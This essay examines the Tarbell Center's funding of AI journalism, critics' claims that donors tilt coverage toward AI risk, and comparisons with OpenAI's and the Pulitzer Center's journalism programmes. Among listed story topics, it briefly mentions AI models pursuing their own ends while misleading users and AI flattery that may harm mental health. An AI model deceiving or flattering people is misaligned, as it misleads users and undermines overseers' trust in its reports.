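Tarbell's recruitment of the class that included the NBC reporter provides some evidence for Downes's point. When it advertised those fellowships to effective altruists, Tarbell described its ideal applicants as people who wanted a career in journalism and were concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that it does not judge applicants on "ideological alignment". But the advertisement was aimed at effective altruists, and Tarbell may have chosen many fellows who never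 saw it. Many people who worry about AI can also report on it fairly. If this kind of selection matters, it should still affect the fellows' coverage as a whole, so the next step is to read what they wrote.

### The Washington Examiner's review

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and concluded that donors sceptical of AI were paying for reporters who "go on to report stories amplifying their concerns". Its main finding was that AI safety and regulation were "among the topics that appeared most frequently".

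The article does not state how many stories the reviewers read, how many dealt with each topic, or how they decided what counted as a story about safety. The most important omission is a comparison with other AI reporters. Safety and regulation were major news in 2025, and the argument over California's SB 53 alone would have produced many stories on both. If 40 percent of the fellows' articles were about safety and regulation, that would suggest a tilt only if their colleagues on the same beat covered those topics much less, say in 15 percent of their articles.

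The list of topics also fits the accusation poorly. The Examiner mentions stories about chatbots that could enable self-harm or eating disorders, risks to sensitive data, deepfakes and misinformation, cheating, bigotry in AI models, damage to the historical record, and data centres' energy use. These are mostly harms that people already report. Only one topic, the tendency of some models to pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the central worry about existential risk, that people could lose control of a powerful AI system.

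Donors with quite different priorities want reporters to cover present harms. The Ford Foundation's $525,000 *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* grant pays to train 1,000 journalists to cover AI. Its stated aims include turning policy debate toward "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". A funder who considered talk of extinction a distraction could therefore approve of most of the Examiner's list, so the list is not evidence that Tarbell's fellows favour existential risk over other problems.

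The NBC story could still be evidence of a broader tilt toward bad news about AI. An AI-safety donor might welcome stories about deepfakes or self-harm because they make regulation more popular, even if the donor's real concern is catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's grant, earmarked for reporting on "current & future harms from AI", fits this criticism much better. The grant's suggested topics include the most capable AI models, the inner workings of AI companies, their lobbying, and explanatory reporting, and Tarbell could use other money for stories about AI's benefits. Even so, the institute was openly paying for stories about harm. The earmark is better evidence of a donor's preference than anything in the NBC story, although it applied to reporting grants and not to the fellows whose work the Examiner reviewed.

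The Examiner found a few positive stories but gave them little weight because the same reporters also wrote negative ones. It cites a fellow at the *South China Morning Post* who reported that AI had made a Chinese technology company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study of whether excessive flattery by AI models could harm mental health. A reporter on the AI beat would normally write both kinds of story. The Examiner also observes that negative headlines attract far more reader attention, which gives newsrooms a commercial reason to publish them regardless of who pays the reporter. Only a comparison with reporters on the newsrooms' own payroll could separate the effect of donor funding from that of this commercial incentive.

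The Examiner makes a similar unsupported inference about The Argument, a centre-left outlet that is not one of Tarbell's hosts. Open Philanthropy gave the outlet $1 million in June 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Examiner lists articles The Argument later published that criticise AI companies, including a positive review of a book arguing that the companies risk destroying humanity. But the grant was for other subjects, and the Examiner does not show what The Argument would have published without it.

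The critique's strongest point is about the quantity of AI coverage. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, reportedly to save money, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. Outside money paid for an additional AI reporter while NBC was cutting jobs. This increases the attention AI gets even if every story is fair. Tarbell would be unlikely to dispute this, since it raises money to increase AI coverage. People can reasonably object that donors should not decide which beats grow while others shrink, but that objection applies equally to the foundations that pay for climate and health reporters.

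A proper test would not be very hard to run. Researchers could collect every AI story the fellows published during their placements, along with the AI stories that other reporters at the same newsrooms published in the same months. Readers who did not know which stories were by fellows could then record each story's subject, its tone, the experts it quoted and whether it discussed catastrophic risk. Editors may assign safety stories to fellows because Tarbell has trained them in the subject, so any difference could come partly from the newsrooms' assignments.

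### The stories Tarbell chose to show

Without such a study, people on both sides rely on examples. Tarbell's Every.org appeal lists twelve stories from across its programmes that it is "proud to have supported". Going by their titles, the stories do not look like a campaign about extinction. One is about whether AI could help engineer a pandemic, and two are about testing AI models for safety. Others cover gambling agents, better benchmarks, a US government agency's interest in Musk's AI model Grok, and a leading AI scientist who left the United States for China.

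Several titles appear critical of a company. One is about state attorneys general reprimanding OpenAI over child safety, and another is about a "shady" American AI company dodging European fines. None is clearly favourable to AI, although the one about building better benchmarks sounds constructive. No title names Anthropic, in which Moskovitz is a major investor, or any of Tarbell's donors.

This is weak evidence, because a title is a poor guide to an article's contents, and a piece on safety testing could easily criticise Anthropic. A fundraiser also picks stories that will appeal to donors, so its choices may differ a good deal from what the fellows usually write. The critical work on Anthropic that Tani mentions disproves the claim that fellows never criticise the company, but without a count of the stories on both companies, it can't show that they treat Anthropic as harshly as they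 treat OpenAI.

The same reasoning applies to stories about the donors. A tough investigation of Coefficient Giving by a serving fellow, published with a disclosure, would be good evidence that the firewall works even when it is most inconvenient. The absence of one from a list of twelve proves little, because few reporters investigate foundations. One Tarbell employee has said the organisation often funds reporting its staff disagree with. If so, Tarbell could publish a list of that reporting, which would be much more persuasive than the stories it is proud of.

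Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, was not convinced that the money was accomplishing much. He reviewed Tarbell in November 2025 for a guide to nonprofits that Manifund excerpts. He thought it had supported "at least one person who went on to do good work", but was not sure the field needed more investment when there was already more technology reporting every day. Someone so sympathetic to the AI-safety movement's concerns might have written a warmer review if Tarbell had been reliably producing coverage that favoured the movement.

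## Larger grants and rival funders, 2026

Until autumn 2026, Tarbell mostly paid individual reporters. In October it opened a fund that pays newsrooms and shows directly, and it plans to give them at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) broke the news in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few could run into the millions.

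Tarbell had already chosen two recipients when it invited applications, which close on 11 December. It gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a new podcast that the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR. It gave another $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team to cover AI's connections to politics, money and power. The remaining money would pay for 18 more grants of the usual maximum size.

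Tarbell's grants for individual stories are far smaller, at $1,000 to $20,000 each, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). Its total giving is less clear. Abu-Fadel puts its earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years, "largely through programs for early-career journalists and individual reporting projects". That figure can't include the fellowship, because divided among just the 23 fellows of 2024 and 2025 it would come to about $17,000 each, and a 2025 fellow could receive up to $70,000.

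The figure also looks too low to cover even the reporting grants. In its Every.org appeal, Tarbell planned to give $350,000 in these grants in 2025, which would leave $50,000 for all the other years, and it held at least two rounds in 2026. Its plan to double the grants to $800,000 a year implies that it was already giving about $400,000 a year. Unless Tarbell fell far short of its plan, the reported total is probably either a single year's budget or a count of only some grants. Even if Tarbell was giving $400,000 every year, the new fund would give away money about twenty times as fast.

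### What changes when a newsroom gets the money

A fellow's editors don't depend on Tarbell for their own pay, but when Tarbell funds a desk or a show, the people who are supposed to resist its influence also need its grant.

Grantees vary in how much they need Tarbell's money. NPR is a large organisation and could lose $250,000 without closing a desk. *Machine Gods* is a start-up with at least four staff besides its hosts, and $480,000 would cover a year of twice-weekly episodes at about $4,600 each. If Tarbell declined to renew, the hosts might have to cut the show or find another donor quickly. They also have funding from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective, and they plan to earn money from advertising, live events and merchandise. If the advertising goes well, they may never need a second grant from Tarbell.

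Tarbell's priorities also matter more when grants are this large. Roush lists them as accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy in the US, UK and EU, incidents, explainers, AI's "transformative potential", China, and the labour market. Recipients keep complete control of their reporting, but a newsroom that wants $500,000 has good reason to propose a team on one of these subjects. Once hired, the team covers that subject every week, even when an editor might have preferred to assign the reporters to something else.

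Most of the list is what any good AI desk would cover. Money in AI politics is the sensitive topic, because Tarbell's main donor also funds groups that try to influence AI policy. Abu-Fadel describes this priority as examining how AI companies "and aligned political groups" influence US politics, while Roush describes it without naming a side. The difference would matter in practice, because a desk that investigated the companies' lobbying but ignored the lobbying that AI-safety donors pay for would give its audience an incomplete picture, even if every report was accurate.

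NPR should be alert to this after its trouble over the Ploughshares grant. The new grant is easier to defend because its subject, "politics, money and power", is much broader than "Iran's nuclear program". It would be better still if the Power and Influence team investigated Coefficient Giving's political influence and disclosed the grant.

A freelancer with a grant for one article needs only a line of disclosure at the end, but a show with a grant needs to disclose it in every episode that covers AI policy or the AI companies, because most people who hear the fortieth episode will not have read the launch announcement. Disclosure is harder on radio. NPR (2026) plans to offer *Machine Gods* to its member stations in early 2027, and someone who turns on a car radio halfway through an episode will miss a disclosure at the start and have no show notes to check.

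### *Machine Gods* and "AI realism"

When they launched the show, the hosts named Tarbell, Hewlett and Emerson as funders in a post on Platformer, the newsletter Newton founded, and promised that funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). Tarbell itself announced the amount.

Newton already has a good system for disclosing a different conflict. Newton's fiancé is an engineer at Anthropic, and Platformer promises in its *Ethics policy* to link to that fact at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry at large. The version of 21 February 2026 predates the grant and does not mention Tarbell, and the grant went to a separate company that Newton and Roose set up for the show. But the same rule would work well for Tarbell's money. An episode about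 Anthropic would then need to disclose both the fiancé's job and the grant, the latter because Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic.

Newton also had a connection to Tarbell before the grant. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a notice for applicants, lists Newton among the judges for a round of reporting grants that closed in March 2026. Tarbell was therefore funding someone whose work and opinions it knew well, and the hosts should mention the connection alongside the money, even though judging other people's applications gave Newton no say over a later grant to *Machine Gods*.

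Roose told Semafor that Newton had previously worked with Tarbell through Platformer, and that Tarbell did not interfere with editorial decisions. This is some evidence that the firewall works, but Roose was describing Newton's experience secondhand and was about to receive $480,000.

In *Introducing Machine Gods*, the hosts Newton and Roose (2026) call their approach "AI realism", which they place between two camps. Sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender think large language models have flaws that will keep them from reaching anything like superintelligence. Accelerationists, whom the hosts associate with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its Republican allies, want the government to spread the technology as fast as possible. The hosts offer "considered uncertainty" instead. They expect neither a preordained dystopia nor a utopia, and want to ask what could go right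 as well as what is bad.

Neither of the two extremes that the hosts reject includes people who fear an AI catastrophe. Both camps tend to play down catastrophic risk, so a position between them suits an AI-safety donor fairly well. The hosts also write that the people now warning from inside the AI companies "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". In their second episode, they interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

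However, the hosts say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists", because coverage that only makes room for panic leaves people feeling hopeless. They say they took the same approach on *Hard Fork*, their earlier podcast at *The New York Times*, so Tarbell's money did not create their outlook. If the grant has an effect, it is a selection effect, giving more airtime to an outlook they already had.

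Crosson told Semafor that the fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives, and that newsrooms need resources of their own to cover AI well. The claim about perspectives has some merit, because a fellow has usually come through Tarbell's course, whereas Newton, Roose and NPR's editors formed their views of AI without it. But two mainstream recipients are too few to show a wider range. Grants to an outlet that considers talk of extinction a distraction, or to one enthusiastic about rapid progress, would be much better evidence. Tarbell could make both from the applications it receives by 11 December.

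### Paying for a viewpoint

Two conservative writers attacked Tarbell more sharply in 2026 than the Washington Examiner had the year before. Jordan Schachtel's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* appeared in The Dossier, followed by Alexander Muse's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* in amuse on X. Both wrote about the small reporting grants, but their best argument applies even more to the large ones.

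Muse uses the term "selection power" for the influence of a patron who never tells painters what to paint, but commissions only those who already paint what the patron loves. The galleries gradually fill with one kind of picture. Schachtel adds that Tarbell concedes the point in its promise of independence, because a panel scores the pitches and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Choosing which pitch is worth thousands of dollars is an editorial decision made before the writing starts.

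Downes had raised the same objection to the fellowship, and it is just as strong here. The panel is also less independent than Tarbell's description suggests, since one of the five judges in the March round was Shakeel Hashim, the editor of *Transformer*.

Still, the argument shows only that Tarbell could tilt coverage. Every editor with a freelance budget also chooses which pitches to pay for, and a successful applicant to Tarbell may need a letter of interest from an editor before receiving any money, in which case someone outside Tarbell must want the story too. The angles Tarbell suggested to applicants in March were varied. They included how companies test models for safety, AI's environmental footprint, its effect on particular professions, and the gap between what the public thinks AI can do and what it can actually do, which is a story an AI sceptic could gladly write.

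Muse has tried to test the theory by applying for a grant. The form included questions about what Muse had published and planned to write, as most grant forms do. Muse expected a rejection and wrote that one would show Tarbell was buying a viewpoint. A rejection would not show this, because Tarbell turns down applicants for many reasons and might reasonably hesitate over one who had just published an attack on it. A fairer test would compare many pairs of equally experienced reporters with similar pitches, where one reporter in each pair expects to find that a danger is exaggerated and the other that it is underrated.

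Muse also makes a strong point about sources. The same donors fund journalists through Tarbell, policy fellows in government through the Horizon Institute, and experts at think tanks such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Muse goes too far in calling this "one voice speaking through three microphones", since people can agree because the evidence persuaded them, and donors naturally fund people they already agree with. But when a Tarbell-funded story quotes a Georgetown expert praising a bill that a Horizon fellow worked on, readers will probably assume the three opinions are independent unless the story mentions the shared donor.

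Both writers are careless with the grant figures. Schachtel says the average of $7,600 per article comes from Tarbell's own figures, but a grant can pay for travel, data and a whole team as well as a writer's time. In Muse's subheading, journalists make "$7,600-$20,000 an Article", which treats the average as a minimum even though grants start at $1,000. Schachtel also complains that readers have no way of knowing about the funding, but opens the article with the disclosure that readers see at the end of a funded story. A fair complaint would be that the disclosure names Tarbell but not Coefficient Giving.

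Their claims about motive need separate proof. Schachtel writes that the donors want AI "regulated to death", and also that Moskovitz would profit from rules that protect Anthropic from competition. Both could be true only if regulation hurt Anthropic's rivals considerably more than it hurt Anthropic. To make the case, Schachtel would need to identify rules that would do that and show that Tarbell's money had helped promote them, but the article does neither. A good part of it covers Moskovitz's donations to Democrats, which are weak evidence of what he wants from AI reporters.

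Muse also links opposition to data centres with foreign money and the interests of China. It acknowledges that this part rests on "motive plus mechanism" and is weaker than the part about effective altruism. None of the article's evidence connects Tarbell to foreign funding.

### What OpenAI and the Pulitzer Center pay for

OpenAI, which had complained about who paid for NBC's reporter, is itself a large funder of newsrooms. It renewed its support for the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, with $5 million in cash and $3 million in product credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. It also promised $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Philadelphia, as Abu-Fadel reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). The cash totals $10 million,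 as much as Tarbell's new fund.

Almost none of this pays for coverage of AI. The Lenfest programme has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 news organisations for two years each, and OpenAI described the first projects as largely about business sustainability and using AI. At *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, the engineer built a chatbot that searches the paper's archive, and two other newsrooms have adapted it. Newsrooms in the American Journalism Project have made tools for translation, data analysis and fundraising. Lenfest refuses to fund newsrooms that mainly want AI to replace human reporting and writing.

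OpenAI therefore has much less opportunity than Tarbell to decide which AI stories get written. But it has a more direct interest in the newsrooms, because it sells the product they are learning to use and they report on the company. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the partnerships were driven by its mission and "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". OpenAI would like the public to hear that message, and the credits may also turn newsrooms into customers. The *Inquirer*'s technology chief said that every use of the models costs something and that it was better to spend OpenAI's credits than the paper's own money.

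A newsroom in that position could go easy on OpenAI without being asked, much as critics feared Gates-funded outlets would go easy on their funder. Neither article offers evidence that one has. Intermediaries choose the recipients, which puts some distance between the company and the newsrooms, but everyone involved knows where the money comes from. Axios, which has its own deal with OpenAI, set a decent example by describing the deal at the end of its report.

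The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting around the world, is much closer to Tarbell in what it pays for. Its AI Accountability Fellowship gives journalists up to $25,000 each, plus training and mentors, for ten-month investigations. The nine fellows for 2026–27 are looking into data centres and other infrastructure, the models governments use to make decisions, and surveillance. The outlets they publish in include Colombia's *El Espectador* and Kenya's Africa Uncensored.

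In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Pulitzer Center accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It wants reporting on the "real and current impact" of AI. The Ford Foundation, whose training grant to the center had a similar aim, also helps to fund the fellowship. A reporter who takes the risk of extinction seriously might feel as unwelcome at the center as a sceptic would at Tarbell.

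This year, for the first time, every fellow must also write and carry out a plan for taking the findings to affected communities and policymakers, called an impact plan. The center already gives smaller grants for this kind of work. Pulitzer Center's *Impact Initiative Grant Program* asks journalists to identify changes their stories could help bring about, and suggests presenting the findings at venues such as legislative hearings. The terms Tarbell has announced for its new fund include no comparable requirement.

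The center wants fellows to ask "from the outset" who can use their reporting. This risks bias, because a reporter who has planned a hearing on a government algorithm before finishing the investigation will find it awkward to discover that the algorithm works well. Presenting a finished investigation to legislators need not bias it, and people harmed by an algorithm may never see the article otherwise.

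| | Tarbell's new fund | OpenAI's two programmes | Pulitzer Center's AI fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the subject | The main donor wants to reduce catastrophic risk and draws on the fortune of an Anthropic investor | The company sells AI to newsrooms that report on it | The center wants attention on AI's present effects, as does at least one donor |
| What the money buys | Desks, shows and series about AI | Engineers, tools and credits | Investigations of AI, each with an impact plan |
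| Control of content | Recipients decide, within topics that Tarbell favours | OpenAI sets no topics; Lenfest limits the use of AI to replace reporters | Fellows report for outside outlets, on the center's theme and with its mentors |
| Disclosure | Tarbell names donors above $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support | The amounts are public; newsrooms have to tell their own readers | The center names the fellowship's main funders |

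In *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, the Tarbell Center once told donors that it hoped to become comparable to the Pulitzer Center in size and impact. If it succeeds, AI reporters will have two large funders with rather different ideas about which dangers matter, and a reporter turned down by one can try the other. That should weaken the selection effect on the question of extinction versus present harms. It would do less for a reporter who thinks AI is mostly going well. Tarbell's interest in "transformative potential" leaves room for that reporter, but OpenAI, the funder with the most obvious reason to want positive stories, is spending its money on engineers.
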